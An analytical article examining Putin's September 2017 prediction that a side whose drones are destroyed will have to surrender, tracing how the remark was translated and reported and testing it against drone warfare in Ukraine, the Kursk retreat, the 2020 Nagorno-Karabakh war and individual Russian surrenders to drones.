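# Putin's 2017 prediction that a side whose drones are destroyed will have to surrender

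## What Putin said on 1 September 2017 and how it was reported

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, told an audience of schoolchildren that a side whose drones are destroyed by the enemy's drones will have to surrender. A drone is an aircraft, vehicle or boat with no one aboard, controlled by a remote operator or its own software. At the same event Putin said that whoever leads in artificial intelligence (AI) will rule the world, a remark that drew far more attention than the one about drones. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and drones came to play a leading role on both sides. The war makes it possible to test Putin's prediction, but only if we know what he predicted, and there is little record of that.

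### The open lesson

Russian schools begin their year on 1 September, the Day of Knowledge. In 2017 Putin marked it with a nationwide "open lesson" from Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow, and the organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'*, from the state-funded broadcaster RT, gave the length as 45 minutes and the number of schools taking part as 16,000. Sherwin's *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren* (2017), for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reported that a half-hour "main lecture" came first and that Putin also took questions.

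Putin was speaking at a careers event. According to an advance notice, the Presidential Library's *President of Russia* (2017), large employers such as the space agency Roskosmos and the nuclear company Rosatom would help talented pupils choose a profession. The pupils watched videos about icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine. Regional elections were due that month and a presidential election the following March, and Alexander Baunov of the Carnegie institute in Moscow told Sherwin that the lesson was of course part of Putin's campaign.

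Putin made the remark about surrender to teenagers interested in engineering, whom he wanted to take up technical work, so it is a poor guide to Russian military doctrine. In his opening remarks he said little about war and talked mainly about competition. He said other countries had more people and better technology, and Russia could keep its sovereignty only by making advances of a new kind. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies, since this was "not the time to talk about sad things".

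### One translation of the drone sentence

The Associated Press (AP) translated Putin as saying, "When one party's drones are destroyed by drones of another ..." This is the last sentence of the AP's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017), in the copy that Fox News published on 19 September.

Just before the quotation, the agency states that future wars will be fought by drones. This statement is outside the quotation marks and is the agency's paraphrase, though people often repeat it as Putin's own wording. The paraphrase may well be fair, but much of the prediction depends on the idea that drones will do the fighting, and that idea has reached English readers only in a reporter's summary.

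Several other outlets carried the drone sentence, including The Moscow Times, an English-language newspaper on Russia. They all printed the same nineteen words, which suggests that they copied one translation, so the number of outlets adds nothing to the evidence. The Moscow Times also printed a closing sentence that is missing from the agency's story, in which Putin said that Russia had to "begin working on this today" if it was not to wait at the back of the line. The newspaper presumably had a fuller account to work from. The closing sentence is also the best clue to Putin's purpose, because in it he uses his forecast about war to urge Russia to start work.

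Other accounts of the day leave the sentence out. The Kremlin's English transcript, as reposted by the newsletter Johnson's Russia List, contains only the opening remarks and has neither the drone line nor the AI line. RT revised its report within the hour, and both versions include the AI line but not the drone line. So does a report on the American local news site GantNews, which used a different translation. Sherwin mentions neither remark. These omissions cast little doubt on the agency's quotation, since a reporter with room for one striking line would naturally pick the one about ruling the world.

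The Russian original of the drone sentence has not been found. The obvious place to look is a report that Evgeny Kalyukov wrote that day for the Russian news outlet RBC. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, cites that report in its second note as the source for the AI line. Translating the English back into Russian would not recover Putin's words, so questions that depend on a single word remain open, including whether "party" meant a country or any fighting force.

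### The "ruler of the world" line

The AI remark is much better attested. In RT's translation, Putin said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Associated Press translated the opening as "the one who becomes the leader". In the same passage, Putin spoke of colossal opportunities and of threats that are hard to predict.

Putin qualified the remark in two ways. He said it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", in the Associated Press translation, while GantNews reports that he warned against a monopoly in any one "pair of hands". He also promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already shared its nuclear technology. That comparison fits Russia's export of power reactors better than anything military, but the qualifications still change the sense of the remark.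 Meyer (2017) pointed this out in Fortune three days later, in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, when he corrected the "more excitable outlets" that had reported Putin was announcing a Russian plan to take over the world.

No account of the lesson has Putin deriving his claim about drones from his claim about AI, or the reverse. Readers of the Associated Press story could easily take the drone claim as an illustration of the AI claim, because four of its five short paragraphs deal with AI and the fifth with drones. But the drone sentence does not mention AI. The closing sentence in The Moscow Times does not settle whether Putin connected the two, because "this" could refer to drones, AI or both.

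Some reporters connected Putin's AI remark to his drone prediction themselves. A passage on The Verge Today, which mirrors a September 2017 article in the technology outlet The Verge, moves from military uses of AI to swarms of small drones with a shared "brain", and then directly to Putin's prediction. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* put the military link in the AI remark itself, reporting him as saying that the country that masters AI will also lead in "military might", a phrase that does not appear in the agency's translation of that line. By contrast, *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, on the American defence site The War Zone, notes that Putin was not speaking specifically about military applications of AI, and quotes the drone sentence further down.

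Most likely, Putin made two separate remarks in one session and the news reports linked them. He linked the two subjects himself in 2020, but that is not evidence of what he meant in 2017.

### How retellings changed the remark

Early reports introduced small errors. The Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) carried a Moscow dateline, and AIwire's *Putin* (2017), a same-day retelling on a technology news site, wrongly placed the meeting with students in Moscow. AIwire also added the word "weaponized" to describe the drones. Wang's *Putin*, written for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, combined two translations of the same remark, so Putin appears to warn twice, in slightly different words, about threats that are hard to foresee. Her closing paragraph contains a larger error. GantNews had described Russian work on cruise missiles that would choose their own altitude, speed and direction, but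 Wang wrote that smart robots make those decisions for drones.

Some reports also changed what the prediction claims. The War Zone reported that Putin forecast wars fought almost entirely by unmanned aircraft, vehicles and ships, but the agency's text has only the word "drones", which many readers in 2017 would have taken to mean aircraft. Meyer wrote that countries would fight future wars with drones and that "drone supremacy" would determine the victor. This is milder than the original, since a side can lose a war without surrendering, and it replaces "party" with "countries".

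The technology site KurzweilAI made the most consequential addition when it wrote "autonomous drones". Nadibaidze places weapons on a spectrum from those a person controls remotely, through those with some automated and autonomous features, to fully autonomous ones. In her usage, an automated machine follows a script with fixed conditions for starting and stopping, while an autonomous one does what a human would ordinarily do, without detailed rules, and is therefore harder to predict. Once someone has switched on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

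According to East-West Digital News' *Putin to Russian students*, Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, observed in 2017 that human operators steered Russia's military robots and drones from a distance, though the Defence Ministry planned to supply the army with AI-powered robotic units by 2025. The best-known early candidate for autonomous use in combat is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made attack drone. A United Nations report of March 2021 suggested that it had been set to choose its own targets in Libya's civil war, but Nadibaidze notes that it remains unclear whether it did so. In June 2025 human operators were still essential to both Russia's and Ukraine's drones, as the title of the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) suggests.

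When a remotely steered drone is shot down, its pilot is usually alive some distance away and can launch another, so destroying a side's drones does not necessarily defeat the people who fly them. Putin's prediction would be more plausible for a force that had handed its fighting to autonomous machines, because it might have few trained people left to carry on without them. Nothing in the quotation shows that he had such a force in mind.

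Public attention soon shifted from the drone prediction to Putin's line about AI. On the Monday after the lesson, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, shared an article about Putin's comments and wrote that national competition for superiority in AI was the "most likely cause of WW3". Later writers have mostly quoted only the AI line. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an analysis in the Texas National Security Review, opens with it alone, and Nadibaidze quotes it alone at the start of her study. A post on an LSE blog offers a benign interpretation, that Putin was pointing to the benefits of AI for business and society, but also leaves out the drones. TechRadar featured the line in *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*. The neglected drone prediction is easier to check because it specifies an event, the destruction of one side's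 drones by the other's, and a consequence, surrender.

### What Putin has said about drones since

Putin returned to the subject in December 2020, in a speech to the Defence Ministry's board. Nadibaidze quotes him as saying that robotic systems, unmanned aircraft and automated control systems could "in the near future, determine the outcome of a battle". The Russian state news agency TASS reported the same day, in *AI use in controlling weaponry in future will largely determine battle outcome*, that he was certain of AI's major role in deciding battles through the control of weapons. This time he did make AI and drones part of one argument. His claim was also more modest than the one he made to the schoolchildren, since it concerned battles and did not mention surrender.

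In November 2021 he told defence officials that the Russian military had more than 2,000 drones and should develop them further, particularly with AI, according to AFP's *Putin Calls for Boost to Drone Arsenal With AI* (2021). By December 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, he wanted drones in every unit from the section up to the battalion, according to TASS's *Putin highlights need to integrate combat drones into single network*. In September 2024 he announced that Russia would raise production about tenfold, to 1.4 million that year, according to Protothema's *Russia*, a Greek news report. At that rate, Russian factories would match the 2021 stock in about half a day. The comparison is rough, because small, cheap drones make up most of the later figure, but it gives some idea of how quickly a country at war can replace the drones it loses.

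At the same meeting he said that whoever responds more quickly to the demands of the battlefield "wins". In 2017 he had predicted that a side would have to surrender once its drones were destroyed, whereas in this later account both sides keep losing and replacing drones, and the side that learns faster wins.

Two weeks later he spoke to students again, this time at Moscow colleges that teach drone technology. TASS reported that he told them drones were "gradually but fundamentally changing the principles of military operations" and could fly missions that had once needed combat aircraft. "Gradually" fits poorly with the forecast he had given the pupils in 2017. By June 2025 he was calling for the rapid development of a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems, according to FBC News' *Putin calls for quick development of drone forces* (2025).

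In 2026 Putin had to speak about drones as a problem for his own side. Ukrainian drones had reached deep into Russia and overshadowed his economic forum in St Petersburg. Michigan Public's *Putin says Russia will bolster air defenses* (2026) reports that he told foreign journalists in early June, "To our regret, some of them break through," and promised stronger air defences. On Russia Day, about a week later, he told servicemen that he knew what it meant to raise one's head with drones "hanging there like flies". The Ukrainian newspaper Kyiv Post, which is not a neutral source but quotes him at length, also reported a soldier's complaint that Ukrainian drones had moved to radio frequencies that Russian ground equipment could no longer detect. Putin answered that Russia needed a flexible system that "stays one step ahead".

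On 1 September 2026, nine years after the open lesson, Putin was at a summit in Bishkek. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had advised airlines to expect drones in Russian airspace, and Putin replied that Russia "will find a way to respond", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin denies reports of impending mobilisation* (2026).

None of these later statements repeats the claim about surrender. That is only weak evidence that Putin has abandoned it, because a wartime president is unlikely to remind his soldiers of a rule under which they might have to give up, and he may still believe it. But his practical answers have all been to build more, adapt faster or improve the defences, and these assume that a side in trouble with drones has choices other than surrender.

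### Two readings of the prediction

On a literal reading, Putin predicted that a state that loses its drones to enemy drones will give up the war. The agency's paraphrase about future wars and the finality of "no other choice" support this reading. On a weaker, local reading, a force that loses the contest between drones in one place must retreat or surrender there. The word "party" allows this reading, and Putin's 2020 remark about the outcome of a battle comes close to it. The literal reading is more natural for the English sentence, but the local one is worth keeping because it could be true and important even if the literal one is false.

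In both readings, one side's drones destroy the other side's. A force may also lose the use of its drones through gunfire, bad weather, a shortage of parts, or jamming, which blocks or corrupts the radio signals used to steer a drone or find its position. Such cases can show what happens to soldiers without drones, but they are only indirect evidence for a claim about drones destroying other drones.

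For the literal reading to hold, three things have to be true together:

1. **Drones do the fighting.** If infantry, artillery and crewed aircraft still do much of it, a side without drones is weaker, perhaps badly so, but it still has an army in the field.
2. **The losing side cannot replace its drones in time.** This depends on two speeds: how fast new drones and pilots reach the front, and how fast the enemy can exploit their absence. Shooting down every drone in the air on a given day does nothing to the factories that will deliver more next week.
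3. **Nothing else can carry on the war.** An army that has come to rely on drones may still have mines, missiles and guns to fall back on, and a beaten army can turn to guerrilla war. Russia, for its part, has nuclear weapons.

The first and third premises are easy to confuse, but the first could be true even if the third is false. An army might do nearly all its fighting with drones and still have enough other weapons to hold out after its drones were destroyed.

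All three conditions are much easier to meet on a small scale. For a few soldiers in a trench, with enemy drones overhead and none of their own, "in time" may mean within the next hour, and "nothing else" covers only what they carried in with them. For a state, "in time" means over months of production, and "nothing else" covers its whole arsenal and whatever its allies will send.

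## Drones against drones in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

### How much of the fighting drones do

In 2022 drones caused less than a tenth of the casualties in Ukraine. By 2025 they caused up to 80%, according to a French Institute of International Relations report cited in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). A 2026 analysis in the Kyiv Independent and a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre also put the share at around 80%. According to the paper, small drones account for 60 to 70% of Russia's equipment losses. The typical weapon is the first-person view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. It often costs only a few hundred dollars.

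These sources probably do not provide three independent counts, because much of the data on drone strikes comes from the Ukrainian military. In Mukhina's *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (2026), Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says the real toll is higher because his pilots count only the Russian losses they can verify in the military's Delta software. But drones may get too large a share of the credit, because their cameras record what they hit and artillery shells leave no such record. Ukrainian units also earn points for each hit. Zelensky described the scheme in a January 2026 speech, *Ukraine Must Maintain Leadership and Prevail in Every Cycle of Technological Development*, and said drones had hit 819,737 targets in the previous year.

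Ukraine's Defence Ministry says that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, or about 30,000 a month (Rushton, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). Re: Russia, a Russian émigré analysis project, uses figures from the Ukrainian General Staff and the British Ministry of Defence to put Russian casualties from all causes at 415,000 in 2025, or about 35,000 a month. If the overall rate has not changed much, drones now cause well over four-fifths of Russian casualties. Kyiv supplied many of these figures, so this rough calculation shows only that the official figures are consistent with one another.

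Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gave an even higher figure in September 2026, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). But Fedorov was counting strikes, and crews often send several drones at one target.

So the premise that drones do the fighting is close to true of the killing at the front, but less true of holding ground. In the same January speech, Zelensky said that infantry still carried out fundamental tasks and that artillery mattered, though "in a different way". Drones have changed how infantry fights. Russian soldiers used to attack in groups of 30 to 50, until the number of Ukrainian drones ended that, according to RBC-Ukraine's report on FPV production, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. Because Ukraine is short of soldiers, machines increasingly hold parts of its line, as Livingstone (2026) reports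 in *'We don't have infantry'*.

Far behind the front, missiles and bombs still do a lot of damage. Ukraine intercepted only 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November 2026, about 8% of those Russia fired, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*. Navot (2026) reports in the Israeli outlet ynet (*החזית קפואה, המלחמה בוערת*) that in early November Russian glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, killed 72 people at a humanitarian aid centre in the Zaporizhzhia region. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, concludes in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that Russia cannot meet all its needs with short-range precision weapons.

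Other weapons undermine the premise that a side without drones could not carry on the war. Russia would still have up to 700 ballistic missiles, according to an October estimate by Ukrainian military intelligence reported in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. Ukraine has fewer soldiers and missiles than Russia, so losing its drones would hurt it more.

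### Losses, production and stock

In 2023 RUSI estimated in *Meatgrinder* that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Ten million a year is over 800,000 a month, so unless Ukraine is building up an enormous reserve, its forces must be using up several hundred thousand a month, far more than they were losing in 2023.

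Ukrainian drone production has grown quickly, with drone deliveries to the Defence Ministry almost 3.7 times as high in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to Powers's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026* (2026). Russian drone losses have grown too. Ukraine brought down a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August 2026, or one a day for every 1.5 km of front, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August* (2026). In October, it brought down more than 43,000 short-range drones of all types, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

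Whether losses on this scale can exhaust a side depends on a simple sum:

next month's stock = this month's stock + production − losses

The best figures are for Russia's Gerans, which are long-range attack drones based on the Iranian Shahed. In October 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence told NV that Russia had about 6,200 of them and was making about 6,000 a month, of which 4,000 had jet engines and 2,000 had piston engines. Russia launched 6,473 that month, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. If we treat the 6,200 as the stock at the start of the month, the sum is:

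6,200 + 6,000 − 6,473 = 5,727

Ukraine shot down 4,859 of those Gerans, but that number does not appear in the sum. A Geran explodes when it reaches its target, so Russia loses every one it launches, whether or not Ukraine stops it. Interception saves power stations and lives, but it leaves Russia's stock exactly where it would have been anyway. To empty the stock, one of the other numbers has to change:

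| Case | Made per month | Launched per month | Time until the stock is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 rates | 6,000 | 6,473 | 13 months |
| Production halved | 3,000 | 6,473 | under 2 months |
| Production stopped | 0 | 6,473 | just under 1 month |
| Launches doubled | 6,000 | 12,946 | just under 1 month |

Russia could launch fewer drones. Even with no stock and half the production, it could still launch 3,000 Gerans a month. To end the launches, Ukraine would have to stop production altogether, for instance by destroying the plants at Alabuga in Tatarstan, where most of the work takes place, or by cutting off the supply of engines.

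Other estimates of the inputs differ a good deal. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* (2026) relays an RBC-Ukraine report that Russia had about 10,000 piston-engined drones in stock and was making only 2,000 jet drones a month, mostly with Chinese engines. But Ukraine's published interception rates imply that Russia launched around 4,000 jet drones in October, so either it was making more than 2,000 a month or it had saved some up. A larger stock would lengthen the wait without changing the conclusion.

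Interception matters more for reusable drones. A reconnaissance copter at the front can fly many missions, so shooting one down reduces Russia's stock. But these drones are cheap, and Russia has kept sending more.

Russia's claims about Ukrainian losses support the same conclusion. Its Defence Ministry says it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, according to Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026). Attacks on Russian refineries and factories still continued throughout the month. In August Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day, or 9,000 a month, and planning for 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Either production has since risen sharply, or the Russian count includes other types of drone, or it is exaggerated.

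### What destroys drones

In the first years of the war, jamming was one of the main threats to small drones. One jammer can affect every drone in range that uses the frequencies it jams. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 km of front.

Two changes have made jamming less effective. Some FPV drones now unwind behind them a thin glass fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands. A jammer has no radio link to block, and the enemy cannot find the pilot by tracing his transmissions, but the spool is heavy and the fibre can snag or break. Other drones carry software for the last part of the flight, where jamming is often strongest. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers towards it even if the link fails.

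Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot usually still finds the target and chooses to attack it. Swarms that coordinate themselves are still largely in development, and Powers mentions a British agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data to build them. The war has therefore not tested Putin's prediction on a force that relies on autonomous machines.

Ukraine defends against the Gerans with aircraft, missiles, jamming, machine-gun teams and interceptor drones, which are built to destroy other drones in flight. Missiles work well but are far too expensive to fire at every Geran. One missile for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. An interceptor drone costs under $2,000, according to the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that buys them. The Ukrainian authorities do not break down their totals by weapon, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the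 Gerans were destroyed by other drones.

Ukraine's use of interceptor drones in 2026 is the closest the war has come to what Putin described. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% between February and March, and that by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) gives a similar number for May alone, so it is unclear whether the figure covers one month or several. Russian launches then fell noticeably, and for a few weeks Ukraine seemed to be winning.

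Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues, who blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the change. These new Gerans fly at 400 to 500 km/h, which is too fast for many of the older interceptors and gives machine-gun teams little time to fire. In October Ukraine stopped 66% of the jet-powered drones, compared with 89% of the conventional Shaheds.

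Ukraine has since caught up somewhat. In one week in late November it shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered drones, though 255 got through, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80% and called the remaining fifth a "bloody awful situation", according to Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). Russia seems to expect the contest to continue. Zelensky says Ukrainian intelligence has obtained Russian plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and other attack drones in 2027, as Fratsyvir reports in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (2026).

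### The retreat from Kursk

The best case for the local reading of Putin's prediction comes from Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian troops crossed the border in August 2024 and took more than 1,000 square kilometres around the town of Sudzha. By February 2025 they had lost more than half of it and depended heavily on a single road from Sumy in Ukraine.

Russia sent some of its best drone crews to cut that road, including crews from Rubikon, a drone centre that the Defence Ministry had set up the year before. They flew fibre-optic FPV drones into trucks and armoured vehicles, and sometimes landed drones beside the road to wait for traffic. Ukrainian jammers had no effect on these drones. Rubikon also specialised in hunting Ukrainian drone crews, since trained crews are much harder to replace than drones. By early March Ukrainian units were struggling to bring in ammunition or take out their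 wounded, and some soldiers walked back to the border.

A good deal else was going wrong for Ukraine at the same time:

- Russia had gathered a much larger force, which included thousands of North Korean soldiers.
- Russian infantry had advanced on both sides of the Ukrainian position, which brought drone crews and artillery closer to the road.
- The United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in early March.
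- On 8 March several hundred Russian soldiers came out of a disused gas pipeline near Sudzha, behind the Ukrainian front line.

Russia announced that it had retaken Sudzha on 13 March. So much happened in the same few weeks that it is hard to say how much of Ukraine's defeat drones caused. Most likely they made the position too dangerous to supply, and Russian infantry then determined how quickly it fell. Without the drones, Ukraine might have held out longer, but it would still have been outnumbered in a pocket with few roads.

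The case also differs from Putin's description because Russia's drones did most of their damage by hitting trucks and crews, and much less by destroying Ukrainian drones. Most of the Ukrainian force withdrew across the border and went on fighting there, which shows that a force with somewhere to retreat can lose the contest between drones without surrendering.

By August 2025 Russian forces elsewhere were also using drones to search systematically for Ukrainian drone pilots, jammers, radars and command posts, according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. Ukraine does the same, and in his January speech Zelensky listed eliminating Russian drone operators among his army's aims.

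### Whether an advantage in drones decides battles

In *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (August 2025), the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, judged that Russian drones had partly succeeded in striking the area just behind the front heavily enough to affect the battle, which neither side had managed with crewed aircraft, and that this was helping Russia advance on key towns. By July 2026 the advantage seemed to be Ukraine's. Re: Russia argued that month that Russia's old strengths counted for much less in this kind of war and that Putin was losing his second military campaign. The Kyiv Independent partly credits drones for stalling the Russian advance, and quotes Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, as saying that Russia "achieved literally nothing" in its spring offensive.

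Others think that drones mainly prevent either side from winning. According to RUSI, drones and other weapons hit the supply routes behind an attack, so the attacking troops outrun their supplies and lose momentum. This gives the defenders time to form a new line. The French institute calls much of the war an "air battle of mutual denial", and Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former Ukrainian commander-in-chief, describes a positional stalemate. Re: Russia calculates that Russia has suffered about 100 casualties for every square kilometre it has taken.

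The two views can be reconciled. A side that falls behind in drones can lose a town or a supply road, as happened at Kursk, but so far neither side has kept an advantage long enough to decide more than that. Russia was ahead in 2025 and Ukraine in the spring of 2026, and Russia's jets then reopened the contest in the air within about two months. Someone who thinks drones are decisive would have to explain why the front has moved so little when the lead has changed so often. The strongest reply is that the advantages have been too small and that a much larger one would be decisive, which the evidence from Ukraine cannot rule out.

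The front barely moved between May and November 2026, according to Cole's *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (2026), although Ukraine made some successful counterattacks. Russia then tried to break through at Dobropillia, a small town in the Donetsk region, but had not succeeded by the start of December, as Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reports. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026), Jomini of the West estimates an 80 to 95% chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run its course, but notes that Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November.

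Neither government is close to surrender. In November their negotiators met in Abu Dhabi and agreed on a large prisoner exchange, but made no visible progress on ending the war. Russia still demands that Ukraine leave the parts of the Donbas that Russian troops have not captured. On 4 December officials from Europe, Ukraine and the United States met to prepare for further talks with Moscow, according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026).

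## Cases in which drones led to surrender

Armenia accepted defeat in its war with Azerbaijan in November 2020, after Azerbaijani drones had destroyed much of the Armenian army's equipment. Neither side in Ukraine has given up, but some Russian soldiers there have surrendered to drones, at first one at a time and then, in 2026, as part of a group of more than 250.

### The Nagorno-Karabakh war of 2020

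Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders that had a mostly Armenian population. Armenian forces won a first war over it, which ended in 1994, and kept control of most of the region and several surrounding districts. On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked to take the territory back.

Azerbaijan had bought armed drones from Turkey and loitering munitions from Israel. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it and explodes. *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three Israeli types: the Harop, the Orbiter and the SkyStriker. The Harop can stay in the air for up to six hours, according to a 2020 publication by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The Turkish drone, the Bayraktar TB2, fires guided missiles and then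 returns to base.

Azerbaijan first had to weaken Armenia's air defences. It fitted old An-2 biplanes with remote controls and sent them over the front as bait. Gulf News' *Azerbaijan's drones owned the battlefield in Nagorno-Karabakh* puts their number at 11. An Armenian crew that fired at one revealed its position, and a drone could then attack the crew. As the air defences thinned, the drones could hunt more freely for tanks, guns and rocket launchers.

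Oryx (2020), a website that counts lost equipment from photographs and video, documented 1,676 Armenian losses, including 255 tanks. Azerbaijan destroyed 844 of these items and captured 796. The true total is higher because not every loss was photographed or filmed. The count covers losses to every weapon, so drones did not cause all of them, and capturing equipment took ground troops. But drones helped with the captures. Browne's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war* describes Azerbaijani footage of a crew scrambling out of a tank and running for the trees although nothing had hit it.

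In early November Azerbaijani infantry took Shusha, a hilltop town that overlooks both the region's capital, Stepanakert, and the main road to Armenia. Special forces climbed to it through wooded hills and fought at close range with light weapons. Azerbaijan announced the capture on 8 November. The truce followed on 9 November, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs. Putin also signed it as mediator. Azerbaijan kept the territory it had taken, including Shusha, and Armenia agreed to hand over three more districts by 1 December. Russian peacekeepers moved into the rest of the region.

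Gulf News reported that officials from Armenia and Nagorno-Karabakh said they had no choice but to sign, to avoid losing more lives and territory. That is very close to Putin's wording in 2017. However, Armenia gave up only territory and kept its government and army. Karabakh's Armenians held part of the region until Azerbaijan took that too in September 2023.

Analysts disagree about how much the drones contributed to Azerbaijan's victory. European Security & Defence (2021), a defence magazine, called the war the first modern one "primarily decided by unmanned weapons", but also said that the victory was not extraordinary given the balance of forces and that Turkey's stance helped keep Russia from intervening on Armenia's side. An analysis on the website of the Azerbaijani news agency Turan says that drones are the most widely held explanation. It also lists the explanations that Azerbaijan's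 army was bigger and better equipped and that Turkish advisers directed it. During the war, RSIS argued that the drones did so well because Armenia's air defences were weak.

Azerbaijan also had more troops and weapons in the first war, which it lost, so numbers alone do not explain its victory in 2020. Drones are an obvious possible cause, but so are Turkish training and years of spending on the army. Armenia fought on through six weeks of drone strikes and signed only when Shusha had fallen and Stepanakert was about to follow, which suggests that drones were not enough by themselves. Most likely the drones destroyed the equipment that Armenia needed to stop the infantry, and the infantry then took Shusha, whose loss made further resistance hopeless.

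The case also fits Putin's prediction badly because Azerbaijan's drones destroyed air defences, armour and artillery, but very few drones. Armenia had few drones to lose and did not depend on them. Azerbaijan probably lost more drones than Armenia did. Asia Times cites a report of 24 losses, with a warning that none of the loss figures is authoritative. Azerbaijan's victory therefore provides little evidence about what happens when two drone forces fight. Putin made his December 2020 remark about drones deciding battles only a few weeks after the war ended, and he may well have had the war in mind.

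### Russian soldiers who surrendered to drones

In late November 2022 Ukraine released footage of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone to the place where Ukrainians captured him, according to *The "I Want to Live" Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. A Ukrainian official named Yatsenko said in a report carried by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald that nobody had planned this, but it worked well enough that the army made it a procedure.

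Ukraine's General Staff published its instructions in a Russian-language video in December. According to Balachuk's *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones* (2022), a soldier who wants to surrender first contacts "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian project for such Russians, and receives directions and, if necessary, coordinates. The project also gives him a time window for the drone's arrival. When the drone appears, he raises his arms and then follows it to a meeting point with Ukrainian troops, according to Meduza's *Ukraine General Staff posts Russian how-to video for guided surrender* (2022). A soldier who uses this procedure has decided to surrender before he sees the drone, which guides him to the people who take him prisoner.

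A Russian soldier also surrendered near Bakhmut on 9 May 2023, but to a drone that had been sent to kill. *Occupier surrenders to Ukrainian drone near Bakhmut* (Romanenko, 2023) reports that a drone company of Ukraine's 92nd Brigade spotted the soldier, who asked the crew not to bomb him, and that they dropped a note telling him to surrender and follow the drone. The Wall Street Journal later published the drone's footage, which shows him surrendering in a trench. The company's commander confirmed the surrender to CNN and said that the soldier threw away his gun when he realised he was going to die, according to *Ukrainians were 'ready to eliminate' Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says* (McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych). The soldier walked to a Ukrainian position, where troops took him into custody.

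The prisoner, Ruslan Anitin, gave interviews in enemy custody, so he may not have spoken freely. In Fakty's *We are like hamsters in a maze* (2023), he says that the mercenary group Wagner had taken command of his unit and threatened to execute anyone who retreated. One of its men led him and two other conscripts to a position, told them to hold it for a week, and left. Business Insider's *A Russian draftee says he surrendered to a Ukrainian drone* (2023) reports that both comrades were wounded and killed themselves, leaving Anitin alone under fire. He had no officer, no support and no safe way back, so he might have surrendered to almost anyone who offered him the chance. The drone mattered because it let the Ukrainians offer him that chance in a place none of their soldiers could safely have reached.

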